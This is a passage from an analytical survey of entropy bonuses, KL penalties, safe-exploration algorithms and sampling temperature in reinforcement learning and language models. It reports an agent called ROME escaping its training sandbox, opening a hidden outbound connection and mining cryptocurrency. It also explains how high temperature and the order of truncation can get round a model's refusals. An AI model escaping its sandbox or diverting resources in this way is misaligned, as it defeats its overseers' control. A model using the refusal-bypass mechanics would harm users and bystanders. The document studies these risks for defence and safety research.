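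If exploration fades during training, the risk of a fatal action depends on how fast it fades. Suppose the probability of the fatal action at the nth opportunity is 1/n. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent will eventually take the action. If the probability is instead 1/n² from the thousandth opportunity onward, the total risk from then on is only about 0.1%, even if the agent runs forever. But when exploration fades this fast, the agent may also never discover that some other action it rated badly was safe and valuable.

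The theorem is a good argument against exhaustive exploration but a weak one against entropy bonuses in particular, because it applies equally to agents that explore to gain information. Those agents explore much more than an agent that has a low alpha and always takes its most probable action after training.

### Asking someone who knows

The central obstacle in safe exploration is learning that an action is catastrophic without taking it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) sorts research on the problem by the assumption used to get around this obstacle. Some methods assume the agent is given the safety rule in advance, and others assume it has a safe action to fall back on or a person to ask.

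Cohen, Catt and Hutter chose the last of these. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It sometimes defers to a mentor, who chooses the action, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor must be someone who can be trusted not to cause the disaster in question. Letting a person veto the agent's own experiments would require more of that person, because someone who would never carry out a complicated and dangerous plan might still fail to recognize one.

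In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) examined how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help. They treat the reward at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and multiply these probabilities to get the overall chance of avoiding it. In general, an algorithm either keeps asking forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the absence of catastrophic risk, both the rate of asking and the agent's shortfall against the mentor approach zero.

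A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), has the agent act alone when its situation closely resembles one it has already asked about, and ask for help otherwise. The paper also requires the agent's total shortfall to shrink towards zero. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the total grow more slowly than the number of steps, which would allow, for example, a thousand mistakes in the first million steps. The pessimistic imitator described earlier relies on help in a similar way. An entropy bonus works in the opposite direction from all of these methods because it rewards the agent for acting at random whether or not its situation is familiar.

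### An entropy floor and a cost limit in one problem

Robots in practice seldom have a patient mentor, so much of the applied research lets the agent explore alone and limits the harm it may do. The designer adds a cost signal, separate from the reward, such as 1 point for each step in a hazardous area. SAC-Lagrangian, which Ha and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds a limit on this cost into SAC. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, write the problem as

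maximize the expected return, subject to:

expected discounted cost ≤ d

average entropy at each step ≥ H0

One network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost. The policy maximizes estimated future reward plus alpha times entropy minus kappa times estimated future cost. Kappa rises while the estimated cost exceeds the limit d and falls when it is below d. Alpha adjusts in a similar way to keep entropy from falling below the floor H0.

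The two conditions conflict if safe behaviour leaves too little room for randomness. No policy can then meet both, and the algorithm would keep raising alpha and kappa against each other. Yang and colleagues advise setting a low entropy floor in safety-critical tasks or leaving it out. They chose SAC for its exploration and still want the agent to explore widely at first, but they prefer it to end up with a nearly deterministic policy.

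SAC-Lagrangian needs only a cost signal that marks each unsafe step, not a map of the hazards, so it learns where the hazards are by entering them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no knowledge of its environment cannot strictly keep to a safety limit while exploring.

Even after training, an agent can obey a limit on expected cost and still exceed that limit in most episodes. In one example, an agent has two chances to move, each move adds 1 point of reward and 1 point of cost, and the limit is 1.95. An agent that moves 90% of the time has an expected cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and incurs a cost of 2.

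### The average of the worst outcomes

Worst-Case SAC (WCSAC), the algorithm Yang and colleagues propose, limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead. CVaR is the average cost over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 2 in 95 episodes, 50 in four and 1,000 in one. The average is 13.9, which satisfies a limit of 15. The worst 10% are the episode with a cost of 1,000, the four with a cost of 50 and five with a cost of 2, so the CVaR is 1,210/10, or 121. If the limit of 15 applied to the CVaR, the agent would have to change its behaviour.

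The researchers tested the algorithms on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding hazardous areas. Each step in a hazard added 1 to the cost, which had a limit of 15. Each algorithm trained three times for three million steps. Early in training, the agent sometimes entered a hazard and could not get out. All the algorithms with a safety constraint eventually kept the cost within the limit during training, and the more risk-averse versions of WCSAC had fewer violations before that. The table shows the costs and returns in 300 test episodes after training, on the map with a fixed hazard.

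| Algorithm | Average cost | Average of the worst 10% | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no safety constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian had a lower average cost than plain SAC but did far worse in its worst episodes. The worst 10% of its episodes (30 episodes at 141.8) account for about 99% of its total cost. With only three training runs, one bad policy might explain much of this. Still, an engineer who compared only average costs would have chosen SAC-Lagrangian, despite its worse accidents.

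CVaR is less strict than its name suggests. Because costs are never negative, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes can be at most ten times the overall average. If a disaster costs 1,000 and everything else is free, a limit of 15 on the overall average allows disasters in 1.5% of episodes, and the same limit on the worst tenth allows them in 0.15%. A designer could tighten the limit by raising the cost of a disaster or averaging over a much smaller share of the worst outcomes, but the agent has to estimate those outcomes from experience, and an agent that has never had a disaster will not include one in its estimate.

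WCSAC also assumes that costs follow a bell curve, which describes rare disasters poorly. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) replaces the bell curve with a network that learns the shape of the cost distribution. The algorithm had the lowest cost in seven of ten standard tasks, and in tasks with a speed limit it reduced costs by 19% to 63% compared with the best existing methods. These lower costs do not mean that the agent had no accidents.

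*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that the limit on violations should be exactly zero where an unsafe state means a car accident or a broken robot, since any higher limit permits an arbitrary amount of harm. It also reports that, to make progress, algorithms needed a measured violation of around 17 in the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 in tasks with a speed limit. In a small example in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), an agent learned to stay safe from nearly every state where safety was possible, after 196 samples and only four failures. Four failures are acceptable for a toy robot, but not if the first one is a catastrophe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves a bound on the probability of failure throughout training, but its agents still failed sometimes, mainly because the network that estimated the danger was inaccurate early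 on.

### Learning caution where mistakes are harmless

An agent can make its first mistakes in a simulator or laboratory. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), a "guide" agent first trains in a setting like this, which has the same hazards as the real task but not the task itself. The guide learns with SAC-Lagrangian and earns reward for moving around. A second agent, the student, then learns the real task. When the student incurs its first cost in an episode, the guide takes over for the rest of that episode. A KL penalty also pulls the student's policy towards the guide's, and the weight of the penalty shrinks as the student becomes safer.

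The researchers compared this with other methods in three simulated navigation tasks, ten times each. The easiest had one hazard, and the hardest had eight hazards in new places every episode. SAC-Lagrangian without a guide broke the cost limit early in training on the two easier tasks and never became safe on the hardest. The student with a guide stayed within the limit throughout training on all three tasks and by the end could act safely on its own. The only other method that stayed within the limit had access to an expert already trained on the real task.

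Simply starting SAC-Lagrangian from a policy trained in the safe setting did not make it safer. Using the guide often at first and then gradually less on a fixed schedule was not enough either. Both results suggest that the agent needs continued access to a cautious policy while it learns the new task, as with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference.

In the same study, a guide trained only to maximize entropy within the cost limit was safe but covered little ground, and its student learned more slowly. Random steps tend to cancel out, so a walker who takes a thousand steps left or right at random typically ends up only about 30 steps from the start. High entropy in an agent's actions therefore does not guarantee wide exploration, which weakens the usual reason for accepting the risks of high entropy.

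The method depends on a simulator that gives the right cost for every kind of danger in the real task. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real task if the costs carry over exactly, and they acknowledge that the policy may offer no protection if the costs change. They do not count the guide's own mistakes, which is fair if those are harmless. But "safe" here means that the average cost is below a limit, so an episode may still include a few unsafe steps. The guide takes control only after the first unsafe step, which is too late if that step is itself catastrophic, such as a step off a cliff.

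### Planning for the worst plausible model

Recent methods try to intervene before the first unsafe step. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a cautious policy and a set of models of how the world might respond to its actions. Before each action, SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it takes the action and then hands control to the cautious policy. If the total reaches a set limit, it hands over control without taking the action. With a limit of 15 and a cost so far of 4, it would take an action with an estimate of 9, for a total of 13, but not one with an estimate of 12, for a total of 16.

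SOOPER explores boldly only inside its learned simulation. It gets a bonus for going where its models are uncertain, which rewards filling gaps in its knowledge rather than randomness. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training episode satisfies the cost limit. In their experiments, SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks where the real dynamics differed from the simulator's. They also used it to train a real remote-controlled race car to get past three tyres. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and kept costs within the limit throughout.

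The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the world responds smoothly to the agent's actions, and that the true dynamics lie within the models' plausible range. A hidden trapdoor would violate the last two assumptions. The guarantee concerns expected cost over an episode, and the researchers leave limits on particular states, and learning without resets, to future work. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, requiring the agent to satisfy its constraints in every sampled model. It reports safe exploration in simulation and on real robots without an explicit exploration bonus.

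If the designer can describe the danger in advance, the agent has less to discover. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares plain SAC with a method that uses such a description and a model of the robot. The constrained robot stayed safe throughout training and ended with performance similar to SAC's, while SAC's final policy was safe in only some tasks. In air hockey, the constrained robot's fast movements could still cause small violations because the model left out the motors' torques.

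Together, these studies suggest that prior knowledge is a better safeguard than either a high or a low entropy bonus. SAC-based agents can become safe during training, but those that stayed safe from the start had a guide, a cautious policy or a good model.

### An agent that left its sandbox

Language-model agents can explore in ways their designers did not think to penalize. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes a case involving an open-source agent called ROME. The team used reinforcement learning to train ROME to complete software tasks, which it did by using tools and running code in an environment meant to be isolated. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

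The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring at times when ROME was using tools and running code. In the most striking case, the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. It had also diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. Its instructions didn't include either action, and its tasks didn't require them. Axios reported the story in March 2026 in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered the outlet's questions, so the public account rests on the team's own report.

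*Let It Flow* provides no evidence that an entropy bonus or the lack of a KL penalty caused the violations. Its stated training objective has neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty towards a reference policy. The paper describes no experiment that added either term and counted the violations, and it does not confirm that the runs in question used exactly this objective.

The objective includes a term that trains the agent to imitate expert actions at difficult points. This minimizes KL(expert || policy), which does little to stop an agent from acquiring bad habits. A KL penalty with the policy as the first argument might have helped if the model almost never showed such habits before reinforcement learning. The team does not report how often it did.

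If the published objective was in use, the incident shows that unwanted exploration does not require an entropy bonus. Sampling already makes a language model's output random, and a tool can turn an unlikely sentence into an action on a real computer. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but without a comparison with the earlier model, it could also have been a rare behaviour that the earlier model already had and that appeared over a very large number of episodes.

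The firewall detected the problem, which was not visible in the training curves. SAC-Lagrangian and its successors would not have helped, because they need a cost signal and nobody had defined a cost for mining cryptocurrency. The team later built training examples in which the correct response is to avoid security traps. These examples give the agent the missing information about the dangers the team thought of.

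### An experiment that could settle the question

The SAC studies mostly compare ways of handling cost and do not establish how much of the danger during training comes from entropy. A direct test would place a hidden, irreversible hazard in a task and vary only the entropy bonus, including a version with none. Agents without the bonus would need another way to explore, adjusted so that all groups learned the task equally fast, because an agent might otherwise avoid the hazard only by failing to learn anything.

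The researchers would count the training runs in which the agent ever entered the hazard, because an average cost can hide a disaster. They would also need many runs, since ten runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

An experiment should first teach half of the agents about a similar but visible hazard. If the entropy bonus led the other half into the hidden hazard more often, the critics would be right that exploring without knowledge is dangerous. If the bonus helped the agents with earlier experience avoid the hidden hazard, the defenders would be right that its safety margin extends to dangers an agent has not met. Both could be true, in which case an engineer should add the bonus only after the agent has learned some caution.

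Researchers could train four copies of a language model in a sealed environment, one for each combination of using or omitting an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, and count forbidden tool uses before, during and after training. If the count rose equally in all four, the task reward would probably be the cause. If the count was already high before training, a KL penalty for departing from the original model would have preserved the problem.

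## Whether training keeps or removes a language model's rare outputs

Engineers who train language models to solve mathematics and programming problems usually worry about too little randomness. A model tends to settle on a narrow set of answers during training, and this entropy collapse can stop it from improving. A model can lose nearly all its entropy while a rare harmful output becomes more likely, so critics of entropy bonuses cannot rely on collapse to remove such outputs.

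### Why training on checkable answers reduces randomness

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer or tests its code and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* credits the model DeepSeek-R1 with making this approach popular.

GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an "advantage" of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

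Reinforcing a token lowers entropy if the token is already likely and raises it if the token is rare. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) approximates the dividing line as a probability of e^−H, where H is the entropy at that position. When H is 0.25 nats, the dividing line is 78%. Penalizing a token has the opposite effect. Because a model mostly samples likely tokens, most of the tokens that training reinforces are already likely.

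Xu and colleagues added up these effects while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. Early in training, the decreases in entropy far outweighed the increases. Entropy started at about 0.25 nats per token, dropped sharply within 50 steps and was soon close to zero. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model and also traced the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Less varied training data made the collapse worse.

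Chance alone also tends to lower entropy. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers 50% each, and sampling noise is equally likely to move it to 60–40 or 40–60. Each answer's average probability is still 50%, but entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove under a technical condition that such noise lowers expected entropy even when every answer earns the same reward. The result holds even if that reward is −1, although penalizing likely answers usually spreads probability out.

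Some of the decline in entropy is harmless. Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers usually had several times as much entropy as correct ones, so a model that makes fewer mistakes has less entropy overall. If correct answers have an entropy of 20 nats and wrong ones 60, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% lowers the total from about 52 to 28 nats, even if the correct answers stay just as varied.

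Entropy collapse matters for learning because training can reinforce only the answers the model samples. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that for a softmax policy the gradient of expected reward is at most twice the policy's entropy, so a model with almost no entropy has almost stopped learning. It may have learned a lot by then, and Jin and colleagues found that on most benchmarks, entropy did not reliably indicate performance.

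### Why an entropy bonus can fail in both directions

An entropy bonus is a less effective remedy for language models than for robots. A simulated robot such as the hopper sets a few motor values at each step. A language model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens, thousands of times per answer, and nearly all of those tokens would be nonsense at any given point.

Suppose a model is certain of its next token and then moves 1% of the probability to other tokens. Its entropy rises to 0.063 nats if it splits the 1% equally between two sensible alternatives, and to 0.171 nats if it spreads the 1% evenly over 100,000 tokens, most of them nonsense. An entropy bonus is therefore 2.7 times as large in the second case.

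A large vocabulary also narrows the range of entropy bonuses that are large enough to matter but don't overwhelm the reward. Suppose a softmax policy has one useful token and 99,999 useless ones, each worth 1 point less. It picks a useless token 0.02% of the time at alpha = 0.05 and 82% of the time at alpha = 0.1. With only three useless tokens, it would pick one 0.01% of the time at alpha = 0.1.

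Shen's theory gives an upper limit on how far a model trained with an entropy bonus can fall short of the best one. Part of that limit is

alpha × L × ln( V / N^(1/L) )

where L is the length of the answer in tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary and N is the number of best answers. The limit grows with length and vocabulary and shrinks when more answers are equally good. A real model may lose much less, but a toy test with 100,000 actions showed the same pattern. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

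Mistakes also accumulate over the course of an answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, about 95% of 3,000-token answers will contain at least one nonsense token. The model then has to continue from text that includes the nonsense, which can make its next choice less certain. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* that this chain reaction causes entropy to explode. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy coefficient of 0.001, entropy did not explode, but with a coefficient of 0.005 it exploded at step 40. In an example from the exploded model, the probabilities for the first token were almost uniform across the vocabulary, and the text was largely meaningless.

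Entropy can also explode late in training. When Xu and colleagues used an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.01, this happened after about 400 steps, and the answers became much longer. One likely reason is that in GRPO, a group of answers that all get the same reward provides no learning signal. As the model masters its training problems, more groups are like this, which leaves less reward signal to counteract the entropy bonus.

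The added randomness did not help the model find more solutions. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Xu and colleagues found that at least one of 32 attempts was correct 50.1% of the time with the entropy bonus and 59.8% of the time without it.

### Restricting the bonus to useful tokens

Shen's method, AEnt, calculates the entropy bonus using only the model's more likely tokens. In the main experiments, it leaves out the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary. It also raises the bonus's coefficient when entropy falls below a chosen range and lowers it when entropy rises above that range. Leaving out a third of the vocabulary reduces the maximum entropy by only 0.4 nats out of about 12, so under Shen's formula the smaller vocabulary can explain little of AEnt's gains. The gains may depend more on which tokens AEnt leaves out than on how many.

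SIREN, the method of Jiang and colleagues, is more selective. It measures entropy over only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% and the threshold is 80%, SIREN keeps the first two and rescales them to 62.5% and 37.5%. It uses only the positions with the highest entropy, which often hold words such as "Then" that steer the reasoning. It also penalizes changes in entropy from its starting level, whether up or down, so training does not reward ever more random outputs.

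Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, balances increases and decreases in entropy without using a bonus. It estimates how much each token's update will change entropy, then rescales the updates until the total increase equals the total decrease. If some updates in a batch would lower entropy by a total of 3 units and the others would raise it by 1, OPEFO halves the first group and multiplies the second by 1.5, so that each group changes entropy by 1.5 units.

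The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks. The studies used different training data and tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Model | New method | No bonus | Plain entropy bonus | With new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AEnt | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Qwen-1.5B | AEnt | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SIREN | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
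| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OPEFO | 45.5% | 47.8% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | OPEFO | 44.8% | 48.0% | 51.9% |

The OPEFO rows exaggerate the benefit of balancing entropy, because OPEFO also updates the model once per batch of answers instead of eight times. GRPO with that change alone scored 50.1% on both models, although its entropy still collapsed. SIREN's largest gain came when the model took a majority vote among 32 answers. It solved 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 33.3% with a plain entropy bonus, a difference of only three problems. These gains are modest and concern mathematical ability rather than safety.

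### Whether a KL penalty favours a single answer

A KL penalty is another common defence against collapse. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the best policy under such a penalty is often itself collapsed, so better optimization would not help. For any two answers, it satisfies

π(y1) / π(y2) = [ reference(y1) / reference(y2) ] × exp( (r1 − r2)/beta )

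The KL penalty's coefficient, beta, is often as low as 0.001. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one gets a reward 0.1 higher, training makes it about 10^43 times as likely as the other. If both get the same reward, their relative odds stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of beta, so training never corrects that model's preference for one good answer over another.

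This is compatible with the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a KL penalty keeps the probability of every action above zero. An output with a probability of 10^−43 meets that condition, but in practice it will never be sampled.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The formula explains why training did not correct this preference, but not why the preference became absolute or why any run would end on 2. Sampling noise of the kind Huang and colleagues describe could explain both. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* would instead attribute the collapse to maximizing expected reward.

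GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix called MARA. It gives extra reward to good answers that are unlikely under the reference model, so that the best policy gives every answer above a quality threshold the same probability. In the number task, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 almost equally often.

MARA would be dangerous if a harmful answer passed the quality check. Suppose the reference model gives the harmful answer a probability of one in a million and the most common good answer 10%. At beta = 0.1, MARA would add 0.1 × ln(100,000), or 1.15 points, to the harmful answer's reward, and the optimal policy would produce both answers equally often. MARA can do this only after the model has sampled the harmful answer, but it amplifies any rare mistake that the reward function scores like a rare success.

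### What forward KL preserves

Some researchers blame collapse on the order of the two policies in the KL penalty. The usual penalty, KL(policy || reference), is called reverse KL, and KL(reference || policy) is forward KL. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that reverse KL reinforces the first successful solution a model finds, so they train with an approximation of forward KL instead. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL that could help models keep their skills and solve more problems when given many attempts.

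The experimental evidence is mixed. Forward KL did much better than reverse KL in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), where the reference was a modified version of the current policy. Reverse KL did better in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, probably because forward KL kept more entropy than was useful for mathematics. GX-Chen and colleagues think the direction of the KL matters less than beta and the size of the rewards, and show that forward KL also preserves the relative odds of equally rewarded answers.

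For rare harmful outputs, however, the order matters a great deal. Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy rules out something the target can produce, as *MaD-RL* (2026) notes, so a policy penalized this way can never completely drop any of the original model's outputs, including harmful ones. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under a forward KL penalty is

π(y) = beta × reference(y) / (Λ − r(y))

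where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a rare harmful output earns 0, everything else earns 1, and beta = 0.1. Then Λ is about 1.1, and the harmful output becomes only 11 times rarer than in the reference. Under reverse KL it would become about 22,000 times rarer. The table shows how many points below the other outputs the harmful one must score for larger reductions.

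| Reduction in the harmful output's probability | Gap needed with reverse KL | Gap needed with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 0.7 points | 100 points |
| 1 million times | 1.4 points | 100,000 points |
| 1 billion times | 2.1 points | 100 million points |

A dangerous output's probability falls exponentially with the gap between its reward and that of better outputs under a reverse KL penalty, but only in inverse proportion to that gap under forward KL. Forward KL is therefore poor at removing known dangers, as well as at preventing new ones. This matters because the KL term in common GRPO code has, on average, the gradient of forward KL.

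### An output with a probability of one in a million

An output with probability p contributes −p ln p to a policy's entropy. For a probability of one in a million, this is 0.000001 × 13.8, or about 0.000014 nats. If the policy's total entropy is 0.25 nats, that is about one part in 18,000, so an engineer watching an entropy chart would not notice if the output disappeared or became ten times as common.

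Entropy can fall sharply while a harmful answer becomes more likely. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two safe answers and gives a harmful one once in a million tries. After training, it gives one of the safe answers 99.9% of the time and the harmful one 0.1% of the time. Its entropy has dropped from 0.693 to 0.008 nats, but the harmful answer has become a thousand times as likely. Low entropy alone guarantees a risk below one in a million only if the entropy of the whole answer is under 0.000015 nats and the most likely answer is safe.

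Measuring the KL divergence from the original model does not solve this problem. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates a policy that copies its reference except for a new behaviour that appears 5% of the time. The new behaviour raises reverse KL much more than forward KL, but both effects shrink in proportion to the behaviour's frequency. The simulation uses 2,048 samples, which would almost certainly contain no example of a one-in-a-million behaviour.

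The effect of training on a rare harmful output depends mainly on the output's reward. Training with a reverse KL penalty and a small beta can make the output far rarer if it fails the automatic check, but makes it more common if it passes. Suppose a model writes working code 20% of the time, and once in a million tries it writes code that passes every test but also deletes the user's backups. The optimal policy under this penalty keeps the relative odds of all passing programs the same, so as the pass rate approaches 100%, the destructive program becomes five times as likely, or one in 200,000. Entropy may well fall even as this program becomes more likely.

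Often, the model will never produce a rare harmful output during training. Xu and colleagues sampled 256 answers at each step, or about 102,000 over 400 steps. An output with a one-in-a-million probability would have about a 10% chance of appearing at least once. Training would still change that probability, because all of a network's outputs depend on the same weights, but the reward would not directly control whether it rose or fell. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that reinforcement learning can improve one behaviour while leaving another intact. It presents this as a way for a model to keep its earlier knowledge, but harmful behaviours could survive in the same way.

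AEnt and SIREN do not solve this problem either. They stop the entropy bonus from favoring nonsense, but a command to delete the backups consists of ordinary words, each of which may be quite likely where it appears. A moderate bonus poses a more serious risk than a full entropy explosion, because it leaves the model competent and makes unusual but coherent answers more likely. After a full explosion the model would be useless but might be safer, since a model that picks evenly from 100,000 tokens writes any particular ten-token command once in 10^50 tries.

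Experiments that vary the entropy coefficient can test this only if they also measure harm. Jin and colleagues trained models with coefficients from −0.001 to 0.002 and found that the models with less entropy were more overconfident, giving high probabilities to wrong answers as well as correct ones. They measured accuracy, diversity and confidence, which are weak evidence about rare harmful outputs.

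In a better test, researchers would first teach a model to produce harmless stand-ins for harmful outputs, such as fixed lines of code, at known rates of one in a thousand and one in a million. Some stand-ins would make an answer fail the automatic check, others would let it pass, and others would appear only on subjects that the training does not cover. Researchers would then train copies of the model with every combination of four entropy coefficients, including zero, and three KL settings (reverse, forward or no penalty). Each of the 12 combinations would need several runs because results vary by chance.

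Because each stand-in is a fixed string, researchers could calculate its probability after a given prompt by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without sampling millions of answers. The sampling temperature would not affect the result. According to the formulas, stand-ins that fail the check should almost vanish under reverse KL but persist under forward KL, while those that pass should become more common under both. If the entropy bonus made the stand-ins more likely than in the runs without it, the critics of entropy would be right about language models too. If the stand-ins on untrained subjects changed just as much as the others, how the network generalizes would matter more than the choice of bonus or penalty.

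## Whether higher sampling temperature makes language models less safe

After training, whoever sets the sampling temperature, T, can still change how often a language model's rarer outputs appear. In tests on seven open models, T = 2 clearly weakened refusals of harmful requests, while T = 1, a common default, weakened them much less. The tests covered short chat answers, so the results may not apply to agents that use tools.

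### How temperature changes the odds

Because a token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/T), the odds between two tokens follow a simple rule:

odds at temperature T = exp(difference in logits / T) = (odds at T = 1)^(1/T)

If a rare token has odds of one in a million at temperature T = 1, its odds are one in a trillion at T = 0.5, one in 10,000 at T = 1.5 and one in a thousand at T = 2. An entropy bonus that multiplied the token's odds by ten at T = 1 would multiply them by about three at T = 2.

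A large vocabulary causes the same problem at high temperatures as with an entropy bonus. If 100,000 nonsensical tokens are each a hundred million times less likely than the one sensible token, the model samples a nonsensical token 0.1% of the time at T = 1 and 91% of the time at T = 2.

When the temperature T is close to zero, the model picks the most likely token at each step, which is called greedy decoding. This makes its answers more consistent, even when the most likely answer is harmful. If the odds are two to one in favour of the model helping with a dangerous request at T = 1, they are four to one at T = 0.5, and under greedy decoding the model helps every time.

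### Why the start of an answer matters

A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a change at the start can redirect the whole answer. Suppose the odds of a model opening with "Sure" instead of a refusal are one in a thousand at T = 1. At T = 2 they are one in 32. After "Sure", helpful instructions may be the most likely continuation, so a single unlikely token can be enough to produce the harmful answer.

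*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. In the paper's own tests, the open model Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests from one benchmark under greedy decoding, and 87 of the refusals began with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I".

A model's tendency to refuse is present before it generates any text. In all seven models in the study, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether greedy decoding would produce a refusal. Sampling can override this tendency. At T = 2, 43% of Qwen2.5's samples for requests it refused under greedy decoding departed from the greedy opening within four tokens.

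But an unusual opening often still leads to a refusal. For harmful requests that Qwen2.5 refused under greedy decoding, the share of samples with a standard refusal opening dropped from 72.5% at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2, while the share of coherent answers that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the other samples refused in different words, for example by pointing out that breaking into a house is illegal.

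### Cutting off unlikely tokens

To keep high-temperature text readable, engineers usually discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. All three methods set the probability of every other token to exactly zero, which a softmax policy can never do.

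A higher temperature can bring back tokens that top-p sampling would otherwise exclude. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 97% at T = 1, and three other tokens, including "Sure", have 1% each. With top-p set to 0.95, only the refusal token is kept, so the model never opens with "Sure". At T = 2, the refusal token drops to 77% and the others rise to 7.8% each. Top-p now needs all four tokens to reach 95%, so the model opens with "Sure" 7.8% of the time. This happens only if the software applies temperature before top-p. If it applies top-p first, the probability of "Sure" stays at zero.

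Min-p gives a more predictable limit. If the software applies the temperature first, a min-p setting of m keeps a token only if, at T = 1, it was at least m^T times as likely as the top token. With m = 0.1 and T = 2, that threshold is 1/100, so a token one-millionth as likely as the top token can't be sampled.

Truncation can fail to rule out a rare dangerous action because it removes individual tokens, and dangerous actions usually take several tokens to write. If each token in a ten-token command has a probability of 25% given the tokens before it, the whole command has a probability of about one in a million. Each token could still survive truncation, so the command would remain possible.

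Truncation can make high temperatures more dangerous by keeping text coherent, because a model that produces gibberish can't give useful help with a harmful request. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with its default top-p of 0.9, an automatic detector flagged 70.5% of its outputs as garbled at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. They switched this model to p-less sampling, a newer truncation method, which kept its text coherent. This is useful for creative writing at T = 2, but it also makes coherent harmful answers possible.

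### Seven models at three temperatures

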